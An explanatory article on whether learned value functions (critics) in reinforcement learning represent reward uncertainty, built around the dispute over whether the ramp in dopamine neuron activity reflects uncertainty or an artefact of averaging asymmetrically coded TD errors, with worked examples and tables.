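# Whether learned value functions represent uncertainty or only appear to when trials are averaged

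## What is a critic, and what would it mean for one to represent uncertainty?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards without being shown the correct answers. Many of these systems have an actor, which chooses what to do, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic is needed because rewards often come late. A move in checkers may decide the game thirty moves later, and the actor needs some evaluation of the move before then. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, described the critic as a device that turns predictions of future reward into immediate feedback, so that an actor trained only on that feedback still improves in the long run. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program used a forerunner of this method. Critics now also help train language models. For example, *ProAct* (2026), a method for language-model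 agents in interactive environments, builds on the textbook definition of what a critic estimates.

A critic predicts the average reward, which leaves out how uncertain the reward is. Still, some recordings look as if a critic-like system tracks uncertainty. In 2003, neuroscientists reported that the average activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys climbed while the animals waited for an uncertain reward, and they interpreted this ramp as a signal of uncertainty. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, replied that the ramp could come from averaging many different trials, each running from a starting cue to an outcome. The same doubt applies to artificial critics. Resolving it for any critic requires a definition of value, a definition of uncertainty (there are several), and a standard for what counts as representing uncertainty.

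### Value and the temporal-difference error

Value is the expected sum of future rewards from the present situation. Researchers usually discount it: a reward that comes one step later counts for a fraction γ (between 0 and 1) of the same reward now, a reward two steps later for γ², and so on. With r(t) for the reward at step t,

V(t) = E[ r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + γ² r(t+3) + … ]

where E stands for the expectation, in Barto's words "the average over all the possible future scenarios".

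A critic starts with a poor estimate of this quantity and improves it by comparing each estimate with the next one. The difference is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t) − V(t−1)

The last term is the prediction from a moment ago. The first two terms are an updated version of it: the reward that has just arrived, plus the discounted prediction of everything still to come. A positive error means that the earlier prediction was too low, and the critic raises it by a fraction α of the error, the learning rate:

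V(t−1) ← V(t−1) + α δ(t)

In a neural network, the correction changes the weights that produced the estimate, but the error has the same form. Two differences between papers don't affect what follows. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) number the time steps differently and write the error as r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t), while Niv and colleagues leave out the discount.

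In a simple task with one cue, a light comes on at step 1, nothing happens at steps 2 and 3, and a drop of juice worth 1 arrives at step 4 on half of the trials. The critic stores a separate value for each step, all starting at zero, with γ = 1 and α = 0.1. If the first trial brings juice, the error at step 4 is 1 and V(3) rises to 0.1. On the second trial, moving from step 2 (value 0) to step 3 (value 0.1) produces an error of 0.1 before the juice is due, and V(2) rises to 0.01. V(1) rises on the third trial, as the prediction moves back from the reward towards the cue by one step per trial.

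After many trials all three values hover around 0.5. They keep fluctuating because every outcome still produces an error of +0.5 when the juice comes or −0.5 when it doesn't. For a reward of 1 with probability p, the errors are 1 − p and −p, and their average is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. So a fully trained critic makes an error on every trial of an uncertain task, even though its errors average to zero.

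Discounting makes the values rise as the reward approaches. With γ = 0.9, they become 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5 at steps 1, 2 and 3. They would also rise if the juice were guaranteed (0.81, 0.9, 1), so a rising value estimate is not evidence about uncertainty.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Outcome uncertainty is the randomness in a reward that remains even for someone who knows all the probabilities. If a fair coin gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, seeing earlier tosses doesn't improve the forecast of the next one. Economists call this risk, and machine-learning researchers call it aleatoric uncertainty.

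State uncertainty means not knowing which hidden situation one is in. In a task that Hennig and colleagues modelled, a mouse smells an odour and receives a drop of liquid between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later, except on one trial in ten, when nothing comes. If nothing has come after two seconds, the mouse may be in a trial with a late reward or in a trial with none. It can still predict reward by averaging over the two possibilities, weighting each by its probability given what it has observed so far. Those probabilities make up its belief state, and *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* describes reward prediction under ambiguity as this kind of weighted average.

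Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or training, and more experience would reduce it. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates it with a biased coin whose chance of heads, p, the learner has to estimate from the flips. Suppose the learner starts by treating every value of p as equally likely. After one head and one tail, its best estimate of p is 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. After a hundred of each, the estimate is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 0.035. The learner's variance for the next flip is 0.25 in both cases. Uncertainty about p accounts for 0.05 of that after the first two flips and almost none of it after two hundred, and the rest comes from the randomness of the flip.

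The three kinds call for different behaviour, which is one reason to distinguish them. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar, 2025) describes how an ideal learner responds to each. When it is unsure which situation produced an outcome, it should learn less from that outcome, to avoid crediting the wrong situation. When it has little data, it should learn more. It should make smaller updates when outcomes are noisier, because each one is a poorer guide to the average. An experimenter who expects one kind of uncertainty could therefore look in the wrong direction for the effects of a real signal of another kind. *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty* (Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts, 2011) adds a further level for sudden jumps in the probabilities themselves. For a critic, such a jump matters mostly because old data stop being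 informative, so epistemic uncertainty rises sharply again.

These boundaries are less firm than the terms suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the result better than chance, which would make the aleatoric uncertainty epistemic. The classification therefore depends on how the situation is modeled. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that machine-learning researchers use each word for several distinct quantities, then treat those quantities as interchangeable. They propose starting from the loss function and measuring uncertainty as the loss one still expects after making the best available prediction. Under squared error, this is the variance. TD learning follows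 the gradient of a squared error, so variance is the sensible default for a critic.

In reinforcement learning, *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) separates the spread of the returns, which distributional critics model, from uncertainty about the value function itself, which arises from incomplete knowledge of the environment. A critic's estimate that an option is worth 0.5 on average can have little uncertainty even when the option's payoffs vary widely.

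### What a single number leaves out

A guaranteed reward of 0.5 and an even chance of 0 or 1 both have value 0.5, but the variance is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. No amount of TD training will make a scalar critic's output reflect this difference, because the updates stop moving the estimate up or down on average once the average error is zero. State uncertainty can also produce an output of 0.5, if the critic is equally likely to be in a state that always gives a reward of 1 or in one that never gives a reward. An untrained critic can output 0.5 too, if its initial weights happen to produce that number. Since the output is the same in all four cases, any representation of the differences between them must be in the critic's internal activity.

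Looking inside runs into a different problem when rewards are binary, as they are in a great many experiments. Let the reward R be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its value, with no discount, is p. Since R² equals R when R is 0 or 1, the variance is

Var(R) = E[R²] − E[R]² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The variance is therefore V(1 − V), so anyone who can read the value can compute the uncertainty from it, whether or not the critic does.

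| Chance of reward p | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 |

The two rows do differ in shape. Schultz, Preuschoff and colleagues (2008), in *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty*, used that difference to tell value signals from risk signals: value rises steadily with p, while risk peaks at 0.5 and then falls. This argument is reasonable for a single neuron with a clear hump but weak for a network, which can easily produce a hump. Suppose one unit's activity equals V, and another responds only to the part of V above 0.5. Subtracting twice the second unit's activity from the first's gives a tent shape, zero at V = 0 and V = 1 and highest at V = 0.5. Both units carry only value, yet this weighted sum looks like an uncertainty signal. The choice of probabilities can also make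 the two kinds of signal hard to tell apart. Across the full range in the table, the correlation between value and variance is zero, but across 0.5, 0.75 and 1 alone it is about −0.96, so a plain value signal will look like a signal of certainty.

A hump doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is represented either. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* reports a neural signal that follows p(1 − p) in a task where people estimated a relative frequency, p, and faced no uncertain outcome. It attributes the signal to uncertainty in the internal representation of p.

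The same applies to language models trained with a reward for correct answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interprets the critic's value at each token (a word or piece of a word) as confidence that the final answer will be correct. That is a fair description of what a critic estimates under this reward, but it gives no reason to think that the critic has a separate quantity for uncertainty.

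### The matched-mean test

A matched-mean test compares situations with different uncertainty but the same expected reward, so activity that depends only on value cannot differ between them. *Economic risk coding by single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex* (O'Neill and Schultz, 2015) explains the idea with a coin toss. One game pays 90p for heads and 10p for tails, and another pays 60p and 40p. Both have the same probabilities and an average of 50p, but the standard deviation is 40p in the first and 10p in the second. Economists call this kind of change a mean-preserving spread.

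O'Neill and Schultz ran the test on monkeys, using three cues that each signalled an even chance of a larger or a smaller amount of juice. The cues differed in spread but had the same mean. Because a neuron might have responded to a cue's appearance, the experimenters added a second set of pictures with the same meanings. They also moved the cues between the left and right of the screen and tested safe cues that differed only in amount. Of 126 neurons tested with both risky and safe cues, 16 tracked risk, 42 tracked value and 7 tracked both. That overlap is roughly what chance would produce if the two properties were unrelated, which fits the view that most of these neurons carry one quantity or the other.

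Options matched for value are equal only if the experimenter has the right measure of value. If a monkey's enjoyment of juice grows faster than the volume, a gamble between a large and a small drop is worth more to it than a sure medium drop. O'Neill and Schultz's monkeys did prefer the riskier cues, which is why the experiment needed the safe cues. Artificial critics have a similar problem because many training set-ups clip large rewards. If the limit is 1, an even chance of 0 or 2 has a nominal mean of 1, but the critic will learn a value of 0.5. Matching on the critic's own learned value is therefore safer than matching on the payoffs in the task description.

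### When a representation is explicit

A signal counts here as an explicit representation of uncertainty if it meets three requirements:

1. It is present within single trials.
2. It varies with uncertainty when value is fixed.
3. Later computation uses it.

The three requirements draw heavily on *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2022), in which neuroscientists and philosophers set out when neural activity represents uncertainty. They propose four criteria: activity should change with uncertainty (sensitivity), do so even when confounding variables are controlled (specificity), stay the same when irrelevant features change (invariance), and affect behaviour (functionality). Requirement 2 is specificity with value as the confound, and requirement 3 is functionality. The dopamine dispute is the reason for requirement 1. Walker and colleagues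 treat their criteria as matters of degree, and the three requirements are best treated the same way. They also note that neuroscientists often reserve "explicit" for a code in which average activity rises or falls steadily with the quantity. The definition here allows more formats than that but is stricter about how the code is used.

A critic outputs only one number, its value estimate, but later computation could still use an uncertainty signal inside it. The signal might affect the value estimate at the next step, change how much the critic learns from an error, or reach the actor through layers that the two share. Plain TD learning doesn't train a critic to use outcome uncertainty in any of these ways, because it trains the critic to predict the mean return, which doesn't depend on the variance of a reward.

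Requirement 1 excludes averaging artefacts, which are patterns in the mean over trials, checkpoints or networks that none of the individual cases contains. For example, if a unit switches on abruptly once in every trial, at a moment that varies from trial to trial, its mean activity over a thousand trials climbs smoothly, though its activity in any single trial does not. Niv and colleagues traced the dopamine ramp to a different mechanism, an unequal scaling of positive and negative errors, but in their account the ramp also appears only in the average. An artefact may grow and shrink with the uncertainty of the task, as theirs does, so a strong correlation between the average and the variance doesn't rule one out.

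Uncertainty can be explicitly signalled or an artefact of averaging, but it can also be decodable and unused. Suppose a recurrent critic, a network with a memory of earlier inputs, tracks which cue started the trial. Each cue goes with a particular spread of rewards, so anyone who knows the cue can look up the variance. This information is present in every trial and differs between cues of equal value, yet the network may use it only to produce the right mean. Walker and colleagues describe another possibility, in which an observer keeps a full probability distribution and computes with it, so that uncertainty affects behaviour without a separate signal.

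Researchers tell these cases apart mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses one to estimate value from a language model's own hidden states, instead of using a separate critic. A successful probe shows that an experimenter can decode the information, but not that the network uses it. An intervention changes the internal activity directly and measures the effect on the network's later estimates or choices. If removing the decodable uncertainty has no effect on them, requirement 3 is not met, however accurate the probe was.

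## How did one ramp in dopamine neurons come to have two explanations?

Dopamine is a chemical messenger, and a small population of neurons in the midbrain supplies much of the brain with it. These neurons fire a short burst when a reward comes unexpectedly. Once a cue reliably predicts the reward, they fire the burst in response to the cue instead of the reward. If the reward then fails to arrive, their firing drops below its usual level when the reward was due. A TD error follows the same pattern, and in the 1990s several theorists proposed that dopamine neurons signal this error.

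On that theory, dopamine activity corresponds to the critic's error, not its value estimate. A value estimate can rise during a wait because of discounting, for example, but the error should average zero throughout, so a ramp in dopamine activity needs an explanation.

### The recordings

Earlier experiments had mostly used rewards that the animal could predict well. Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz (2003), in *Discrete Coding of Reward Probability and Uncertainty by Dopamine Neurons*, made the reward uncertain. They taught two monkeys that different pictures meant different reward probabilities (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1). Each picture stayed on screen for two seconds, and a drop of liquid either came or didn't when the picture disappeared. The monkeys licked more during the wait when the probability was higher, so they had learned what the pictures meant. At the intermediate probabilities, they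 licked just as much before a missing reward as before a real one, so they couldn't tell which was coming.

The brief responses of the 188 neurons fitted TD theory. As the probability of reward rose, the burst at the cue grew and the burst at the reward shrank, and firing dipped when a possible reward did not come. But firing also rose gradually from the cue until the reward was due. Across the population, this ramp was largest at a probability of 0.5, smaller at 0.25 and 0.75, and absent at 0 and 1. At 0.5, firing increased significantly before the time of reward in 29% of the neurons and decreased significantly in 3%. When the reward was certain, the figures were 9% and 5%.

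The ramp was small. In one set of recordings, the average firing rate at a reward probability of 0.5 rose from 2.5 spikes per second before the cue to 3.9 in the last half second of the wait. That is an average of less than one extra spike in that half second. Nobody can see a ramp in a single trial of a single neuron at such low rates, so the experimenters followed the usual practice in neurophysiology. They lined up many trials in time and added the spikes, combining rewarded and unrewarded trials.

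Two further experiments varied the size of the reward. In one, with 84 neurons, each picture signalled an even chance of receiving a particular volume of liquid (0.05, 0.15 or 0.5 ml), and the ramp grew with the volume. A larger possible reward raises both the mean and the spread, so this result doesn't show which of them matters. In the other experiment, with 53 neurons from one monkey, every trial brought one of two drop sizes with even chances. Depending on the picture, the drop was small or medium, small or large, or medium or large. The ramp was largest for small-or-large, which has the widest spread, even though medium-or-large has a higher mean, so value alone can't explain the result.

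Uncertainty about something unimportant to the monkeys did not produce a ramp. The neurons showed none when one neutral picture followed another on half of the trials.

### The uncertainty reading

Fiorillo and colleagues concluded that "the sustained activation codes uncertainty", but they didn't say which measure of uncertainty. Variance, standard deviation and entropy (the average information in an outcome) all peak at a probability of 0.5. The researchers warned that the data supported only a monotonic relation, in which activity rises with uncertainty.

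At a probability of 0.5, the variance of the reward is 0.25 from the cue until the outcome, so a signal of that variance would step up at the cue and then stay level. The neurons' activity climbs instead. Fiorillo and colleagues suggested that this is because a monkey can't judge two seconds exactly, so as the wait goes on, it has more reason to expect the outcome at any moment. The neurons might therefore code uncertainty about the very near future, which grows during the wait.

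They also suggested that such a dopamine signal could help direct attention, since in the Pearce–Hall theory of animal learning, attention to a cue depends on how uncertain its consequences are. The signal could also make uncertainty itself rewarding, which would help explain why people gamble when they expect to lose money. Taking risks can be useful in nature, where an uncertain reward often means there is a better predictor still to find.

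If the ramp is a separate signal, it need not be strongest in the neurons with the strongest bursts. Across neurons, the ramp's size was nearly uncorrelated with the size of the burst to an unpredicted reward (about −0.02) or to the cue (0.10). This is evidence against treating the ramp as another product of the TD error, but it is weak because the bursts to the cue and to the reward, which are the same signal in TD theory, had a correlation of only 0.20 with each other.

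### Why a predictable ramp troubles TD theory

TD learning removes any error that an earlier cue can predict. If the error five steps after a cue averages +0.1, the critic keeps raising its earlier value estimates until the whole error has moved to the cue, whose arrival the animal cannot predict. A ramp that reliably follows a cue should therefore disappear with training.

The positive average at the time of the reward is a problem for the same reason. The positive and negative errors should cancel over many trials, but in the recordings they didn't, and months of training made no visible difference.

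Niv and colleagues saw another problem with the gambling proposal. Suppose one action leads to a sure reward and another to an uncertain reward with the same mean. Only the uncertain option has a ramp. But in TD theory, an early choice depends on the predictions available when the animal makes it, and the cue response reflects only the mean. So a ramp that the cue doesn't predict can't make the gamble more attractive when the animal chooses.

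### How unequal coding produces a positive average

Niv and colleagues' explanation keeps the TD error but changes how one reads it from the spikes. Dopamine neurons normally fire only two to four times per second. A neuron that fires 2.5 times per second can rise to nine or ten for a large positive error, but it can't fall below zero for a negative one, however large. Firing rates therefore have much more room to represent positive errors than negative ones, which is called asymmetric coding.

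Let d be the factor that shrinks negative errors, with d = 1 for symmetric coding. For a reward of 1 with probability p, call the critic's value estimate just before the reward V. The error is 1 − V on rewarded trials and −V on the others. The neuron reports the negative error as −dV, so the average coded error is

p(1 − V) − d(1 − p)V

V changes from trial to trial, because the critic keeps learning. With a fixed learning rate α, it is a weighted average of the earlier outcomes, with weights α, α(1 − α), α(1 − α)² and so on, from the most recent outcome backwards. Its own average is therefore p. Since the present outcome doesn't depend on the earlier ones, V can be replaced with p:

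average coded error = p(1 − p) − d(1 − p)p = (1 − d)p(1 − p)

With d = 1, the average response at the time of the reward is zero, as TD theory requires. Niv and colleagues used d = 1/6, which gives an average of 0.208 at p = 0.5, 0.156 at p = 0.25 or 0.75, and zero at p = 0 or 1. These averages are proportional to the variance of the reward, p(1 − p), even though each response represents only a prediction error.

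The result doesn't depend on binary rewards. Take any error δ that averages zero. Its positive values and its negative values must contribute equal amounts, each half of the mean absolute size E|δ|. If a neuron passes the positive half unchanged and multiplies the negative half by d, then

average coded error = ½E|δ| − d·½E|δ| = ((1 − d)/2) · E|δ|

For the binary reward, E|δ| is 2p(1 − p), which gives the formula above. The identity applies to any signal that fluctuates around a mean of zero, not only to reward or neurons. Compressing the signal's negative values makes its mean positive, and larger fluctuations make that mean larger. The leaky rectifier, a common component of artificial neural networks, compresses negative inputs by multiplying them by a small constant.

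Niv and colleagues cite dopamine neurons increasing their firing by about 270% above baseline for positive errors and decreasing it by about 55% for negative ones, but both numbers are the top ends of ranges. Depending on the set of pictures, Fiorillo and colleagues found a median increase of 76% to 270% for an unpredicted reward, and a median decrease of 22% to 55% when a reward with probability 0.5 failed to come. The errors also differ in size, at about +1 for the unpredicted reward and −0.5 for the missing one. If the response on each side were proportional to the error, a decrease of 55% for half a unit would mean 110% for a full unit, and d would be about 0.4. The average at p = 0.5 would then be 0.15 instead of 0.21. This estimate is rough, and a decrease of 110% is impossible, but it suggests that d = 1/6 may overstate the size of the effect, though any asymmetry is enough to produce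 it.

Other recordings suggest a stronger asymmetry. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons encode a quantitative reward prediction error signal*, Bayer and Glimcher (2005) found that the neurons they recorded coded the error only when outcomes were better than expected. This corresponds to d near zero in the formula and an average of up to 0.25.

### How the errors spread into the wait

This explains a positive average at the time of the reward, but the ramp comes before the reward. Niv and colleagues explain the ramp by the way a TD critic learns about time. They gave their model a tapped delay line, in which a different unit becomes active at each step after the cue. Each unit has its own weight, so the critic stores a separate value for each step of the wait.

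Before the reward is due, the error at step t is just the change in value, V(t) − V(t−1), when there is no discount. On the previous trial with the same cue, the critic changed V(t) by α times the error at step t+1, and changed V(t−1) by α times the error at step t. Subtracting one change from the other gives

new δ(t) = (1 − α) × old δ(t) + α × old δ(t+1)

where "old" means the previous trial with that cue. A fraction α of each error reappears one step earlier on the next trial, and the rest of what was already at that earlier step stays there. With certain rewards, this backward movement happens only early in training. Uncertain rewards produce a new error on every trial, so there are always errors on their way back to the cue.

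A few trials worked by hand show the effect. The task is the simple one from before, with a cue at step 1 and a possible reward of 1 at step 4. Here p is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.8, and all three values start at 0.5.

The first trial brings a reward. The values are equal, so there is no error at steps 2 and 3, and the error at step 4 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The critic raises V(3) by 0.8 × 0.5, to 0.9. On the second trial, the move from step 2 (value 0.5) to step 3 (value 0.9) produces an error of +0.4. Then no reward comes, and the error at step 4 is −0.9. This lowers V(3) to 0.18, while the error of +0.4 raises V(2) to 0.82. On the third trial, the remains of the first reward are at step 2, as an error of +0.32, and the missing reward from the second trial appears at step 3, as an error of −0.64. Six trials go like this:

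| Trial | Outcome | Error at step 2 | Error at step 3 | Error at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward | 0 | 0 | +0.50 |
| 2 | None | 0 | +0.40 | −0.90 |
| 3 | None | +0.32 | −0.64 | −0.18 |
| 4 | Reward | −0.45 | −0.27 | +0.96 |
| 5 | None | −0.31 | +0.72 | −0.81 |
| 6 | Reward | +0.51 | −0.50 | +0.84 |
| Plain average | | +0.01 | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| Average with negative errors divided by 6 | | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.33 |

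The plain average is close to zero at every step. When negative errors are scaled to a sixth of their size, the average rises from 0.12 to 0.33. Individual trials may rise or fall, depending on the order of earlier outcomes. From the third trial on, the error at step 3 has the sign of the previous trial's outcome, and the error at step 2 has the sign of the outcome one trial before that. Each trial therefore contains a fading record of earlier rewards, with the most recent closest to the time of the next reward and older ones at earlier steps.

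Niv, Duff and Dayan outline the idea in a short abstract, *Asymmetric Coding of Temporal Difference Errors*, in which a ramp requires both this unequal coding and constant learning from the errors. The average would be flat if the coding were symmetric, and no errors would appear during the wait if learning stopped.

### What the learning rate does

The learning rate doesn't appear in the formula (1 − d)p(1 − p), so it has no effect on the average at the time of the reward. It does determine how much of that average reaches the earlier steps. For p = 0.5 and d = 1/6, the recursion gives these long-run averages:

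| Learning rate | At the reward | One step before | Two steps before | Three steps before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With a learning rate of 1, each error moves back in time at full size, and the average across trials is a plateau. At 0.8, the average near the reward shrinks by a fifth with each step back, which makes a gradual ramp. At 0.1, the average shows almost nothing until the reward is due. A small learning rate mixes the effects of many outcomes at each step, and because these effects have opposite signs, most of the error cancels before the asymmetry can act on it.

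The simulation used a learning rate of 0.8. One of five cues came on at step 5 and went off at step 25, when the reward either came or didn't. Each step stood for a tenth of a second. An error took about 25 trials with the same cue to move back from the time of the reward to the start of the cue. Niv and colleagues let the model learn from the full errors and scaled the negative ones by 1/6 only when they added up the simulated activity. They also gave the model an 8% chance of mistaking one cue for another. Without that assumption, the model would not have reproduced two small responses in the recordings, one to the cue that never led to reward and the other to the reward that always came. Averaged over about fifty trials per cue, the simulated activity had a ramp that was largest at a reward probability of 0.5, much like the recorded one.

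A learning rate of 0.8 is very high, giving the latest outcome four times the weight of all earlier outcomes combined. Niv and colleagues caution against taking the number literally, because it depends on only one unit being active at each step. If many units were active together, a much lower rate per connection would produce similar results. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves the shape of the ramp loosely constrained. The shape also depends on how the model represents time and on eligibility traces, an addition to TD learning that lets one error update several earlier steps at once. If a single unit stays active for the whole wait, the errors don't travel back step by step at all. The ramp's height at the time of the reward is a much firmer prediction than its slope.

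The ramp also lasts only if the learning rate stays above zero. Many machine-learning systems lower the rate during training, and a critic trained that way would lose its ramp while keeping the positive average at the reward. Animals may need to keep learning because the meaning of a cue can change at any time. Niv and colleagues point out that uncertainty may itself keep the learning rate up, as the Pearce–Hall theory proposes. In that case, uncertainty represented elsewhere in the brain could help sustain a ramp that doesn't itself represent uncertainty. They also use the ramp's dependence on the learning rate to explain why it is weaker when the cue ends well before the reward is due.

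A separate simulation suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the details of the original model. In *A Model of Dopamine and Uncertainty Using Temporal Difference*, Thurnham, Done and colleagues (2006) simulated a rat running through a one-way maze of eight states, with an actor choosing when to move and a critic learning the values. Averaged over fifty runs, the errors showed no ramp at first, but a clear one once the negative errors were divided by six. Larger rewards produced larger ramps. A single run showed a mixture of positive and negative errors that revealed the last few outcomes.

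The maze averages are also noisy. At the time of the reward, Thurnham and colleagues obtained 0.16, 0.16 and 0.14 for probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, where the formula gives 0.156, 0.208 and 0.156. With fifty runs, the standard error at p = 0.5 is roughly 0.03, so the low middle value is probably due to chance. An average over fifty trials can therefore easily miss the hump that both explanations predict, even in a simulation with no firing noise.

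### A matter of readout

In this account, the asymmetry affects only how the neurons' firing represents the error, and the critic learns from the full, symmetric error. If it learned from the shrunken negative errors instead, its values would be wrong, although distributional critics make use of this effect. For p = 0.5 and d = 1/6, V would settle at about 0.86 instead of 0.5, where the updates from rewarded and unrewarded trials cancel on average. The coded errors would then average zero, and the ramp would disappear. So the explanation works only if the learning process undoes the asymmetry in the firing.

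Niv and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest two ways a brain might compensate. Connections between neurons could weaken more readily than they strengthen, by just the amount needed. Or a different messenger, perhaps serotonin, could carry the negative errors. Their account therefore needs no uncertainty signal, but it does require a correction, and neither proposed mechanism had been established in dopamine learning when they wrote.

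The difference between expression and learning also affects where the ramp would appear. An experimenter adds up one neuron's activity over many trials, while the brain areas that receive dopamine get the combined activity of many neurons within one trial. If the neurons signal similar errors, combining them leaves the jumps in place, positive on some trials and negative on others. The smooth ramp would then exist only in the experimenter's histogram, and no later computation in the brain could use it.

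### Why a correlation with uncertainty can't decide

Both explanations predict the same pattern across the five cues. In *The Effects of Uncertainty on TD Learning*, Niv, Duff and Dayan describe the modelled ramp as proportional to the variance of the reward, so we would expect a strong correlation with variance under either explanation. Recording more neurons and more trials would make the estimate of that correlation more precise but would not help distinguish the two explanations.

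An averaged TD error can account for the results of the experiment with uncertain reward sizes, although that experiment seems more promising because it separates spread from value. If a cue promises either a or b, with even chances and b larger than a, the average coded error at the time of the reward is (1 − d)(b − a)/4. Only the difference between the amounts matters, so the small-or-large cue ranks first, as in the recordings, even though the medium-or-large cue has a higher mean. An averaged TD error can also pass a matched-mean test, since the formula gives zero for a sure reward of 0.5 and 0.208 for an even chance of 0 or 1.

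The two explanations might differ in how steeply the ramp grows with the size of the reward. Doubling an uncertain reward doubles the average coded error but quadruples the variance, so the artefact is proportional to variance only while the size of the reward stays the same. A neuron that signalled variance would respond more steeply, but one that signalled the standard deviation would also double its response. Fiorillo and colleagues hadn't committed to either measure, and their recordings couldn't have settled the matter because they supported only a monotonic relation between the response and uncertainty.

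The explanations differ in what they predict for single trials. If the neurons signal uncertainty, their activity should climb on every trial, whatever happened on earlier ones. If they report TD errors that travel back towards the cue, Niv and colleagues expect isolated increases and decreases whose timing and sign depend on earlier outcomes. Six weeks after their paper appeared, Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz reexamined the recordings for that dependence in *Evidence that the delay-period activity of dopamine neurons corresponds to reward uncertainty*.

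## Which explanation do the neural recordings favour?

Fiorillo and colleagues raised five objections to the averaging explanation. The two strongest rest on measurements that the TD model has to match. The other three concern how firing relates to dopamine release, what single trials look like, and whether TD errors have to travel backwards.

### Firing, release and single trials

In Niv and colleagues' account, a small drop in a dopamine neuron's firing stands for a large negative error. Fiorillo and colleagues object that dopamine release has the opposite bias. An earlier experiment had found more dopamine per spike at high firing rates than at low ones, so release would exaggerate positive errors further. That is a problem for explaining how the brain learns correct values, but it doesn't affect the ramp, which is measured by counting spikes. *Tamping Ramping* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2015)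 also cites evidence that how long the neurons pause reflects the size of a negative error, so the brain might recover the missing information from the pause.

Fiorillo and colleagues also point to single trials with strong, sustained activity, which the averaging explanation doesn't predict. They admit it is hard to be certain, since any spike could be a small positive error and any gap between spikes a negative one. Thurnham and colleagues looked through many single runs of their simulated maze and found no ramp. They argue that a lucky order of rewards could make an occasional trial look like a ramp.

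These neurons fire so slowly that a few examples can't settle the matter. Even much richer signals, such as the continuous trace from calcium recordings, leave room for doubt. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, a later study, used calcium signals to study animals that timed their own movements. A statistical model classified about half of the single trials as ramps and half as one abrupt step. The researchers favour ramps because of other evidence.

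### No mark of the previous outcome

In the TD model, activity late in the wait is left over from the last trial with the same cue. Fiorillo and colleagues therefore split the trials with a reward probability of 0.5 by whether the previous trial with that cue was rewarded, and compared firing in the last 100 or 500 milliseconds before the reward was due. The difference was not significant in 51 of 54 neurons (p > 0.05), nor was it significant across the population (p > 0.4). The three significant results are about what chance alone would produce in 54 tests at that threshold.

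The size of the difference that the model predicts follows from the recursion for the errors. One step before the reward, a fraction α of the previous trial's reward error reappears. That error was the reward minus the value estimate, and the estimate didn't depend on how the trial turned out. So, on average,

error after a rewarded trial − error after an unrewarded trial = α × reward

With a learning rate of 0.8 and a reward of 1, the errors average +0.4 and −0.4. Dividing negative errors by six gives the activity that an experimenter should see one step before the reward:

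| Learning rate | After a rewarded trial | After an unrewarded trial | All trials together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

At each of these learning rates, the ramp at that step comes entirely from trials that follow a reward. After an unrewarded trial, activity should be at or slightly below baseline. But Fiorillo and colleagues saw no difference between the two kinds of trial when they plotted 28 neurons that they had selected for their ramps.

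A low learning rate α would make the difference due to the last outcome harder to detect, since it is an eighth as large at α = 0.1 as at 0.8. But the ramp also shrinks, to about a sixth, so no learning rate keeps a clear ramp and removes its dependence on the last outcome. Eligibility traces have the same problem. If each update passes a fraction λ of itself to the step before, the difference becomes α(1 − λ) times the reward. As λ approaches 1, the difference disappears, but so do all the errors during the wait, and therefore the ramp.

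The experiment was quite possibly too weak to detect an effect of the previous trial's outcome in a single neuron. Suppose the ramp adds 1.4 spikes per second, the average rise in one set of the recordings, and there are 20 trials after a reward and 20 after no reward. With a learning rate of 0.8, the neuron should fire at about 5.9 spikes per second in the last tenth of a second if the previous trial brought a reward, and at 1.9 if it didn't. The difference in that tenth of a second is 0.39 spikes per trial, with a standard error of about 0.2 if spikes occur at random, so a test would miss the effect in roughly half of the neurons.

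Averaging over 54 such neurons brings the standard error below 0.03, and the predicted difference is then more than ten times as large. Even with a learning rate of 0.1, the difference would be about ten times the standard error if the ramp kept its recorded size. These figures are rough because real neurons differ and don't fire quite at random, but the margin is wide. The 500-millisecond comparison is less sensitive. If each step of the model lasts a tenth of a second, the last outcome affects only the final step of five, and the other four dilute its effect.

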